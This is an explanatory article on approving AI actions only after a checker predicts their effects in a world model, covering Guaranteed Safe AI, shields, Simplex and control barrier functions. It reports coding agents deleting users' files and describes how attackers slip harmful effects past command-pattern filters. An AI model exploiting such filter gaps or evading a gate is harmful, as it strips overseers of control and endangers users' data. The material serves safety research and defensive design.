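# Approving AI actions by their predicted effects in a world model

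## Checking what an AI's output looks like and checking what it would do

Several AI safety researchers propose that an AI system should act only after a separate checker has predicted the action's effects and found them acceptable. The checker makes this prediction with a *world model*, a description of the states that may follow a given action in a given state. People can write the model, or a computer can learn it from data. An action is whatever the system sends out, such as a command on a laptop, a steering angle, a switching order in a power grid or a DNA sequence for a synthesizer. Engineers already build such models by hand for aircraft controllers. The proposals would extend this practice to AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands well enough to trust.

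Many safeguards on current AI agents test only the output itself, such as whether it has the right format, whether a command is on a permitted list, or whether a number is within its allowed range. These tests are *form checks*, which use only the output's syntax and don't predict its effects. A *consequence check* predicts an action's effects in a world model and compares them with a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which states or courses of events are acceptable. A form check takes far less work, so it is useful to know when one is enough.

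### A deleted folder

Suppose an agent tidying a disk issues a command to delete a folder named "old-drafts" and everything in it. The command is well formed, deletion is permitted, and the folder is inside the directory where the agent may work. On nearly every machine, the command frees some space and does no harm. But on one machine, "old-drafts" is a link to another place on the disk, which holds the only backup of the owner's files. The deletion program follows links, so on that machine the same command destroys the backup.

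The command's text is identical in both cases and only the state of the machine differs, so reading it more closely would not have helped. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the action and T(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that may follow, then a form check uses only *a*, whereas the harm depends on T(*s*, *a*).

To catch the error, a consequence check needs information showing that "old-drafts" is a link on this machine and where it points. It also needs information showing that this program follows links, since many deletion tools remove only the link. With those facts and a specification that at least one intact copy of every backed-up file must exist, it is easy to infer that the deletion should be refused. If any of the facts or the specification is missing or wrong, the consequence check can approve the deletion, as the form check did.

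*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands on a user's machine. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde stands for that directory. A stricter check of the command's text could have caught this error, since the missing escape is visible there. Such a check would be of little use for a request to run "python3 setup.py", because the command looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

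The usual defence is a filter that matches each command against patterns. The default filter in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters fail for two reasons. First, many commands have the same effect, so a filter meant to prevent deletion must block "rm", "unlink", "find -delete", a function in Python's standard library and many other alternatives. Second, one command can have many effects, and attackers have used the arguments of permitted commands to write files and run their own code. The study lists filters of this kind as a cause in 52 of the 290 reports. This shows that the problem occurs in practice, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because people report incidents and not the times when nothing went wrong.

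*Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a program that checks shell scripts, the small programs that string such commands together, by working out what they would do to the filesystem rather than searching their syntax for suspicious patterns. Shseer uses a precondition for each command, which must hold for the command to succeed, and a postcondition, which will hold afterwards. The basic form of "rm", for instance, succeeds only if its argument points to a simple file, and fails if the path does not exist or names a directory. By chaining these conditions, Shseer can find a script that might accidentally delete a system directory. This depends entirely on having a complete and correct description of every command, which is a lot to describe. *Caruca* presents a method for extracting the descriptions automatically from the system calls a command makes and the state of the filesystem before and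 after it runs.

When an action is reversible, its effects can be learned without predicting them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so both agent and user can inspect the real effects and undo them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. Prediction is most useful when effects can't be undone, as when a car enters a junction. Reading a password can't be undone either, so the filesystem has to block sensitive reads beforehand.

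### When a form check is enough

Checking only the form of an AI's output is enough if every permitted action, taken from any safe state that can occur, leads only to safe states. Sequences of permitted actions are then safe too, because each action starts from the safe state that the previous one left. Designers can verify that the condition holds once, before the system runs, and approving an action then doesn't require information about the current state of the world.

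An agent that works only with a theorem prover comes close. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, imagine one whose sole power is to add proved statements to a library of formal mathematics. A simple program checks each proof line by line, which is a purely syntactic test, and a correct proof sitting in a library hurts nobody whatever else is going on. (They also count on the agent having learned very little about the outside world, so even here the form check does not carry the whole argument.)

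Outside such closed settings the condition is hard to meet, because "every state" includes machines with unusual setups. A command that normally prints the name of the current folder could do damage on a computer where somebody has installed a different program under the same name. Designers can shrink the permitted list until nothing on it could ever do damage, but an agent that isn't allowed to delete anything can't tidy a disk. It would have to leave "old-drafts" alone on every machine because deleting it would do harm on one. Each time the agent is blocked from a deletion that would have been safe, that is a *false refusal*.

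The two checks also overlap, so treating them as rivals is slightly misleading. To show that a list of permitted commands is harmless in every state, someone has to reason about what those commands do. A well-founded form check is therefore a consequence check that engineers did at design time.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

The current vocabulary of consequence checking comes from a position paper by Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. One of the two lead authors worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme follows the same design. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that several of the co-authors found their separate research plans converging when they met at the AI safety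 summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing cannot establish that an AI system is safe. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any does not show that none exists, and a capable system may behave differently outside the test. The paper calls for the kind of assurance that civil engineers can give about bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and with a better theory of structures the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three parts together produce.

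The world model predicts what would happen as a result of a given output. Formally, it is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A single distribution would be enough for a risk with known odds, such as a disk with a known failure rate. A set can also represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a number on the odds. If a checker has no basis for estimating how likely it is that "old-drafts" is a link, it can keep both possibilities in the set and require the action to be safe under each.

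The safety specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. It resembles the reward functions that engineers use to train AI systems, but it must be possible to satisfy completely, so that a system then has no reason to push further. For example, a specification could require that at least one intact copy exists, but not that as many copies exist as possible.

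The *verifier* checks whether the predicted effects meet the specification. At best, it produces a mathematical proof. Otherwise, it may prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or estimate such a bound, with the estimate approaching the correct value as computing time increases. The definition also makes the demanding requirement that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

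Nora Ammann, another co-author, compared the arrangement in The Cognitive Revolution with older schemes for "boxing" a powerful AI. Those schemes restrict the channels through which a system can affect the world, for instance by letting it only answer questions. She had a low opinion of them because a system that talks to people can persuade them. This arrangement instead uses a *gate*, a component that lets approved actions through and blocks or replaces refused ones. The AI may propose anything, but the gate approves only proposals whose predicted chance of harm is below a set threshold. The AI itself can stay a black box because the gate relies on a separate world model outside it.

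The host, Nathan Labenz, applied the idea to a self-driving car, and Goldhaber accepted the sketch. A large neural network receives camera views and a destination and proposes to accelerate and turn the wheel. Before the car moves, the verifier simulates the manoeuvre for a few time steps in a simple physical model of the nearby objects and their momentum. The car proceeds if the predicted motion meets the specification, which might limit sudden changes of speed and rule out contact with other objects. Otherwise it slows down or pulls over. Labenz also worried that such a check would block the brilliant, unprecedented moves that game-playing systems are famous for. Ammann answered that a world model of Go contains the board and the rules, and a strange but legal move conflicts with neither. Checking predicted effects allows any action with acceptable results, including actions that a list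 of approved outputs would leave out.

### Outputs and outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model because it lets engineers verify specifications over inputs and outcomes, which relate what goes into a system to what then happens in the world. Without one, engineers can verify only specifications over inputs and outputs, which relate what goes into the system to what comes out of it.

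A form check is the crudest kind of input-output specification. In a stronger example, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the specification requires the two programs to be equivalent. This demands far more than correct syntax, and a proof of it would be worth having. But if the C program wipes the only backup, a perfect translation wipes it too, because the specification only compares the two programs and doesn't cover what should happen to the disk.

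Most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice. The sentence "take an aspirin" may help one reader and endanger another who is on blood thinners, so no test of the sentence alone can determine whether it is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust version of this requirement would need a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but this would require a method for reading beliefs out of a neural network, which is also hard to obtain. A specification over outcomes captures what people want, but the guarantee holds only relative to a world model.

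### Six levels of world model

The value of such a guarantee therefore depends on the kind of model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it were built. A high rank is no evidence that anyone can build it.

Level 0 systems have no world model. Without its gate, the driving network in Labenz's example is at this level. Its assumptions about roads and other drivers are implicit in its training data, where nobody can list or dispute them, and the evidence for its safety comes from driving it. If a car covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene, its failure rate on those roads is probably below one in a million miles. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

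At Level 1 the world model is a trained simulator whose internal workings nobody can inspect. For example, a second neural network trained on traffic recordings might take the current scene and a proposed manoeuvre and generate the next few seconds, which the checker then searches for collisions. This is already a consequence check and can catch errors that no form check would. But many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, so a simulator with a high average score on ordinary traffic can still be wrong about the scene where the check is needed. Yu (2026) argues in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of predicted futures and the execution of the chosen action.

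*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes one way to move up from Level 1 while keeping the learned simulator. The agent would refine the simulator through experience and at the same time build a symbolic abstraction of it, a simplified version in explicit terms that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which the error of such an abstraction could be measured, but the combined system is still only a proposal.

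Level 2 moves from one opaque simulator to a machine that generates explicit theories. Each theory is a *probabilistic causal model*, which states what influences what, and how strongly. It can therefore predict the result of an intervention, not just what usually follows an event. Suppose a company's logs show that deleting temporary folders is never followed by complaints. This may be because administrators delete such folders only after checking that nobody is using them. A predictor that has learned only this correlation will approve deleting a folder that is in use. A causal model that includes the administrators' check can avoid this mistake.

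The favoured method at this level is Bayesian. Each theory T receives a weight P(T | D), proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the data D. These weights usually can't be calculated exactly, so a neural network approximates them, and the approximation should improve with more training. The machine's theories still need an external test, and the definition tests whether the generator assigns enough credence to models made by people. For instance, a generator trained on records of infections should put substantial weight on the epidemic models that scientists have published. This test is sensible, but it covers only subjects for which science already has a model.

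At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Language models can draft these as probabilistic programs, which are programs that include random choices, but specialists then check every part. For a self-driving car, the result could be a set of traffic scenes written in Scenic, a programming language designed for this purpose, with explicit assumptions about road layout, weather and how other road users behave. People are hard to model this way because a model of human behaviour simple enough to read would hardly be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead list a whole class of things a pedestrian might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier be required to show that the car is safe under each of them.

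They place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. One of their examples, a hand-written epidemic simulator, is not proven from physics and certainly does not hold in all possible worlds, so Level 3 seems to fit it better.

Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. To be sound, the model must allow a step corresponding to every change the detailed physical system can undergo. It may also allow steps that never happen in reality, in which case it is called an *over-approximation*. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann thought this level might be feasible for hardware components, such as a tamper-resistant chip. Modelling the physics matters in practice because a proof about software that assumes memory works correctly offers no protection against Rowhammer, an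 attack in which a program repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows.

Anything large would take an immense amount of computation. Physics alone also can't answer many questions about safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells contain, which is a fact about the current state of the world that can't be derived from the laws of physics alone.

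At Level 5 the world model disappears again, because the specification quantifies over all possible worlds. The job of a world model is to narrow down the worlds that the guarantee has to cover. At the lower levels a verifier shows that the system is safe in the world, or the range of worlds, that the model describes. If it can show that the specification holds in every world, there is nothing left to narrow down, and no prediction could change the answer. A sorting program is a plain example: its author can prove that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in order, whatever the list and whatever the weather. (Strictly, this covers every world in which the processor runs the program as written, so a small assumption about hardware survives.)

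This is the same condition that made a form check sufficient, and it has the same drawback, which is that hardly any statement about outcomes could meet it. For almost any action, even printing a line of text, one can describe a world in which it causes a disaster. Level 5 is therefore the strongest kind of guarantee but also the narrowest. It can cover properties of the output itself, but little that happens after the output leaves the machine. A single system can combine levels, using rigorous models for its sensors and looser ones for the people around it.

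For most of what people want AI systems to do, then, the check must rely on a model between Levels 1 and 4. How much its approval means depends on two things. The first is how much the guarantee depends on the model, because a valid proof could give no protection if the model predicts something wrongly or leaves something out. The second is whether a good enough model exists for the system in question, since aircraft, computer networks, living cells and national economies differ in how predictable they are.

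## How a proposed action is approved or refused

For now, we assume that the world model is accurate and look only at the checking procedure, which is easiest to follow on a system small enough to calculate by hand. A tank holds 100 litres of water, and the specification requires that it never overflow. An AI system controls the inlet valve, and a gate between the AI and the valve passes on only the commands that a checker has approved.

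### A tank of water

The AI system proposes to open the inlet for 3 minutes. A proposal has to be this specific because nobody can simulate "top up the tank" without knowing how long the water will run.

The checker then needs a *state estimate*, a description of what the present state could be, as the starting point for its prediction. The gauge reads 80 litres and is accurate to within 2 litres, so the estimate is the range from 78 to 82 litres.

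Next comes the set of states that may follow. The inlet delivers 5 litres a minute, give or take 0.5. Water also leaves the tank when people draw it, but they may draw none. Control engineers use the word *disturbances* for influences like these, which affect the result but which the controller does not choose, and the world model has to set limits on them. The level ends highest if the tank starts at 82 litres, the inlet runs at 5.5 litres a minute and nobody draws any water:

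82 + 3 × 5.5 = 98.5 litres

The verifier compares this with the specification. Even the worst case is below 100 litres, and the level was lower at every earlier moment, so the verdict is to approve and the gate sends the command to the valve. (The lower end of the range plays no part here, though it would if the specification also required that the tank never run dry.)

Each litre of uncertainty reduces the amount of water the gate can approve by one litre. If the gauge were accurate only to within 4 litres, the worst case would be 100.5 litres, and the gate would refuse the same command.

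Now suppose the valve takes 1 minute to close and the model assumes full flow until it has shut. The same proposal then lets water in for 4 minutes, so the worst case is 82 + 4 × 5.5 = 104 litres and the gate refuses it. A 2-minute opening has a worst case of 82 + 3 × 5.5 = 98.5 litres, so the gate would approve it.

The refusal may well have been unnecessary. If the tank really held 80 litres, the inlet ran at its average rate and people drew 1 litre a minute, the refused command would have left the tank at 80 + 4 × (5 − 1) = 96 litres. That would make it a false refusal, but the checker still worked correctly, because the information it had did not rule out 104 litres.

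Measuring again can recover some of what is lost through such refusals. Under the same conditions, the 2-minute opening leaves 92 litres in the tank. A new reading of 92, again accurate to within 2 litres, means the tank holds at most 94. That leaves room for one more 5-second opening, plus the minute the valve takes to close. The tank then holds about 96 litres, as it would have after the refused command, and the gate has approved every step.

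After refusing an action, the gate can keep the valve shut or substitute the 2-minute opening. Doing nothing is safe for a tank but not for an aircraft or a walking robot. When the gate refuses an action in one of those systems, it hands control to a simple, trusted controller called the *fallback controller*.

### Why the fallback controller is part of the rule

Under the worst-case rule, the checker approves an action only if the system would stay safe while carrying it out and end in *K*, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, whatever allowed disturbances follow. Both conditions must hold for every starting state in *E*, the set of states in the estimate, and every disturbance in *D*, the set of disturbances the model allows.

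The slow valve shows why ending in a safe state is not enough. At the end of the 3 minutes, before the valve has begun to close, the tank holds at most 98.5 litres. By then the fallback controller can only close the valve, and up to 5.5 more litres will come in while it does. A checker that looked only at the state at the end of the 3 minutes would miss this inflow and approve the action.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so its controller must avoid every state from which the car could no longer stop in time.

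If the fallback condition holds, a short proof by induction shows that the system will be in *K* after any number of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives this proof for its own version of the check. Suppose the system starts in *K*. If the proposed action is certain to end in *K*, the gate approves it and the next state is in *K*. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, and the next state is again in *K*, because *K* was chosen so that this controller can keep the system there. The same argument then applies to the next action. The proof holds however the AI system chooses its proposals.

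### A limit on probability

The worst-case rule doesn't work when an action always carries some risk of disaster. For example, a valve can jam open, so a model that allows for jamming will predict a possible flood every time the valve is opened. The rule would then never approve opening the valve, and no water could be let in.

The probabilistic rule is to approve an action if an upper bound on the probability of a violation is at most a fixed limit. If the world model supplies a set of probability distributions, as in the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the bound has to hold for every distribution in the set.

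If the valve jams open once in 1,000 openings and the limit is 1 in 100,000, the gate refuses the action. Suppose engineers add a second valve in series with the same failure rate. If the two fail independently, the chance that both jam open is 1 in a million, and the gate approves the action. But independence is an assumption in the model, and it may be wrong because grit in the water could jam both valves at once.

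Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Over 100,000 openings, a risk of 1 in a million each time adds up to a nearly 10 per cent chance that the tank floods at least once.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers paired complex controllers with simple ones well before the current proposals for AI. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing a control system's software while the system runs. The new software may have undiscovered faults, so an older, simpler controller stays ready to take over.

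Lui Sha, one of the co-authors, set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, treats Simplex as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In the usual design, engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. At run time, a switch only has to test whether the system is about to leave that set. For the tank with the slow valve, the simple controller closes the inlet, and it can prevent a flood if it starts when the level is at or below 94.5 litres. Because the gauge has some error, the switch has to act when the reading reaches 92.5 litres.

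Engineers make the predictions beforehand, so the run-time check only compares the level with one number. This also avoids the false refusal in the example, because the AI system can open the inlet and is interrupted only if the level gets too high. The check requires a gauge that can be read continuously and an action that can be interrupted.

### Shields computed from a specification

Working out the recoverable states by hand is practical for a tank but for few other systems. *Shielding* automates the work. Alshiekh and colleagues developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such a program will sometimes try dangerous actions, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards.

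An algorithm builds the shield from a coarse model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100". The model must be an over-approximation, which means it allows everything the real environment can do. The algorithm treats the model and specification as a game in which the environment makes any move the model allows, the controller answers with an action, and the controller loses if an unsafe state ever occurs. It finds every position from which the controller can keep the system safe forever. These positions correspond to the set *K*, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to stay within them. The controller's winning strategy can also serve as the fallback controller, so nobody has to design one separately.

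Alshiekh and colleagues also use a 100-litre water tank as an example. Theirs takes in 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and loses up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least 3 seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. The specification doesn't include a 93-litre limit, but the shield forbids opening the valve above that level because 3 seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

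A shield can act before the learning program chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the program can rank possible actions, and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe action. The shield has to stay in place after training, because a program whose mistakes are always corrected may never learn to avoid them. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of the run.

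### Shielding Pac-Man

Later shields allowed actions that carried some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move. A *model checker*, a program that exhaustively analyses a formal model, then calculated the risk of each move Pac-Man could make in each position. This risk is the probability of being caught within the next 10 steps if Pac-Man plays as safely as possible after the move. They stored the results in a table, so the shield only had to look them up during play.

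The shield permits a move if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest move. With δ at 0.5, a move may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because an absolute limit can rule out every move. When Pac-Man is nearly cornered, every move is dangerous, but the shield still permits the least risky one.

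They compared a learning program with and without the shield over 300 training games in each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield made a large difference in the smallest maze. In the largest, Pac-Man won no games even with the shield, although his average score rose from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. The fallback condition is meant to prevent this. The shield calculates whether Pac-Man can survive the next 10 steps, but not whether he can keep surviving after that.

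The predictions stop at 10 steps for three reasons. Over an unlimited time, the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, so it can't be used to tell good moves from bad ones. Errors in the learned model of the ghosts also accumulate over longer predictions, and each additional step requires more computation.

### Why some false refusals are unavoidable

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the relative limit used for Pac-Man does not guarantee any limit on the risk over the whole course of events. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with known probabilities for which state follows each action in each state.) In one of their examples, an agent faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of disaster and can also choose to take two gambles, each with a 10 per cent risk. A shield can permit each gamble separately,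 but an agent that takes both has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent chance of disaster.

An ideal shield would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would stay within the limit without it. When the limit is zero, a shield of the original kind does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in every model, and a five-state model is enough to show this.

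In the proof, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes a disaster, and the limit on the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. An agent that would press only one of the two buttons is within the limit, but an agent that would press whichever button it found causes a disaster every time. When an agent reaches for a button, the gate has no information about what it would have done in the other room. If the gate allows both buttons, the risk can reach 100 per cent, but if it blocks either one, it will stop some agent that was within the limit.

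In the tank example, the false refusal came from uncertainty about the level and the flow. Here the model is exact, but the gate must still refuse some acceptable behaviour, because a limit on total risk depends on everything an agent might do, while the gate observes only one run.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe and as permissive as they can be made without becoming unsafe. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it permits a blocked choice only if the total risk would stay within the limit even under the worst combination of permitted choices. In a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 20 per cent, an unshielded agent that ignored safety reached a bad state 24 per cent of the time. A zero-risk shield allowed only 21 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed 54 per cent, with a risk of 16 per cent. A shield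 that limited only the risk added by each action allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent.

### Simulating the fallback controller at run time

A shield computed in advance must cover every state, including the many that never come up. Bastani's *model predictive shielding* instead does the calculation at run time, for the current state only. It simulates the proposed action for one step, then the fallback controller for up to a fixed number of further steps. The gate approves the action if the simulated system avoids unsafe states and reaches a set of states where engineers have already proved that the fallback controller keeps it safe. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over for that step. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if time runs out, the gate can safely treat the action as refused.

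Bastani builds the fallback controller in two parts. For a running robot, one part brings it to a halt and the other keeps it standing. Only the part that keeps it standing needs a proof in advance. The part that stops the robot can be an unverified neural network, because the check simulates what the network will do each time before relying on it. If the network is bad at stopping the robot, the check will refuse more often and the robot will run less.

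Bastani tested the method on a standard problem in which a cart must move along a track while balancing a pole. The learned controller was trained on runs of 200 steps. Without a shield, it kept the pole within the permitted angle on runs of that length, but essentially never on runs of 1,000 steps. With the shield, it was safe 100 per cent of the time at both lengths. The shielded cart did not travel as far as the unshielded one, and a version without the recovery part of the fallback controller hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region where the proof held.

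This is a good result on a small problem with favourable assumptions. The method assumes that the laws of motion are known and deterministic and that the sensors are accurate. *E* therefore contains a single state and *D* is empty, so one simulation is enough. With an uncertain state or a gusty wind, the checker would have to follow a set of possible futures. Bastani also used a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion to find the region near rest, so the formal proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

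### Control barrier functions

Many machines take commands on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle or a flow rate, so the gate can often adjust an unsafe command instead of refusing it. A control barrier function lets the gate make the smallest adjustment that keeps the system safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, presents this as the counterpart of stability in control engineering, because the function keeps a system inside a chosen set of states rather than bringing it towards a chosen point.

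Designers start with a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(*x*) + g(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. Then *h* is a control barrier function if at every state in the safe set some available command satisfies

∇h(*x*) · (f(*x*) + g(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(h(*x*))

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often multiplication by a positive constant. The inequality allows the safety margin to shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. At the boundary, where the margin is zero, it may not shrink at all.

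For the tank with a valve that responds at once, *h* can be the remaining room, which is 100 litres minus the level. If the constant is 0.5 per minute, the net inflow per minute may be at most half the remaining room. At 82 litres the limit is 9 litres a minute, so the inlet can run at full flow. At 96 litres the limit is 2 litres a minute, and the gate throttles the valve.

With the valve that takes a minute to close, the same *h* no longer qualifies, because when the tank is full and the valve is open, no command can stop the inflow in time to satisfy the inequality. Designers would have to subtract the water that flows in while the valve closes from the tank's remaining room. Requiring every safe state to have a command that satisfies the inequality therefore serves the same purpose as the fallback condition.

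Most of the work is finding a suitable *h* in advance. At run time, the gate solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the AI's proposal. The inequality concerns only the present rate of change, so the gate doesn't simulate the future. This makes the method fast enough for vehicles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

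### The cost of computing what can happen

The worst case for the tank took one line of arithmetic because the state is a single number and the values that push it highest are obvious. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable can take 100 values, two variables give 10,000 states and ten give 10²⁰. Bastani notes that many methods for verifying safety in advance can handle only a few dimensions.

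The checker can save work by enclosing the reachable states in a simpler, larger set. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of over-approximation where feasible, because the larger set still includes every dangerous state the system can reach. But the extra states can cause false refusals. For example, if water flows between two connected tanks and the checker keeps a separate range for each, it will allow for both being full at once, even though filling one drains the other. When the equations are nonlinear, the excess grows quickly from step to step, and verification can fail for a safe system.

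Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety also makes the model smaller. Jansen and colleagues ignored which dots Pac-Man had eaten, since that doesn't affect whether the ghosts catch him, and for one maze this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². That was still too many to analyse at once, so they considered each ghost separately, ignored those too far away to arrive within 10 steps, and divided the rest into many smaller models of about a million states each.

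In recent experiments by Heck and colleagues, the largest model had 87,000 states. Calculating the lowest achievable risk for every state took less than a second, and the shields then handled between about 700 and 3,000 checks a second on one processor core, which is fast enough to supervise many machines. But 17 files that may each be present or deleted already have 131,072 possible states, and a laptop holds far more than 17 files. A checker for an agent that tidies disks therefore can't list every possible state. It has to work with conditions on the files that a command affects, as the script checker Shseer does.

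## How errors in the model weaken the guarantee

A verifier proves statements about a world model. Even if it correctly proves that no approved action leads to an unsafe state in the model, an approved action may still do harm if the real system does something the model ruled out. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a summary of research on proofs about computer-controlled machines, acknowledges that its theorems cover a real machine only to the extent that the model describes it adequately.

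A model's *fidelity* is how closely its predictions match reality for the things it represents. Effects that the model doesn't represent are a separate problem. No model of a physical system has perfect fidelity, so the practical question is how much a given amount of error weakens the guarantee.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan of *n* steps is safe in the model. Suppose also that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *e*, given that it was right at every earlier step. The model is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *e*, at the first two steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and at all *n* steps with probability at least

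(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the model is right throughout, the proof covers what actually happens. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore take (1 − *e*)ⁿ as the minimum confidence that the proof justifies about the real world.

An error rate *e* of one in 1,000 steps gives a guarantee of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over 1,000 steps. A car whose gate checks ten actions a second takes that many steps in under two minutes. A guarantee of 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps needs an *e* of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

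| Chance of error per step | Guarantee over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These figures are lower limits, and the real chance of staying safe may be much higher because many wrong predictions are harmless. For example, a half-empty tank won't overflow if its inlet runs slightly faster than the model allows.

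The formula depends on the phrase "given that it was right at every earlier step". Suppose instead that 0.001 is only the share of runs in which the model errs at any particular step. The errors could then be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one. Each step would still have an error rate of 0.001, but no run would be free of error, so the guarantee would be zero.

A probabilistic model needs a more careful definition of error. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) compares two systems that move at random between labelled states. Roughly, the systems are ε-close if each can match any move of the other to within a probability of ε, and the states they reach are again ε-close. Over *k* steps, the two systems' probabilities for any set of observable histories then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than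 *k*ε. Bian and Abate prove that this bound is tight, so improving it requires knowing more about the systems. They warn that a more obvious measure of closeness, the plain difference between the systems' transition probabilities, is too weak, because the bound can then reach 1 after two steps however small ε is.

If the calculated chance of a flood within 1,000 steps is 1 per cent, and the model's error per step (ε) is at most 0.00001, their result implies that the real chance is at most about 2 per cent. But if the specification limits the risk over those steps to 1 in 100,000, the same ε makes the calculation almost worthless, because the possible error is about a thousand times the limit. The model would have to be accurate to about one part in 100 million per step for the possible error to be no larger than the limit.

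For any *e* above zero, (1 − *e*)ⁿ also shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. A small chance of error per step therefore can't support a claim that a system will stay safe indefinitely, which is what the fallback condition requires.

### Over-approximation and its cost

An over-approximation, which is a model that allows every real behaviour, avoids this loss. If the verifier proves that every behaviour the model allows is safe, then every real behaviour is safe. This holds for any number of steps, without the factor of (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The model can be inaccurate in almost every detail, as long as its only mistakes are allowing behaviours that cannot really happen.

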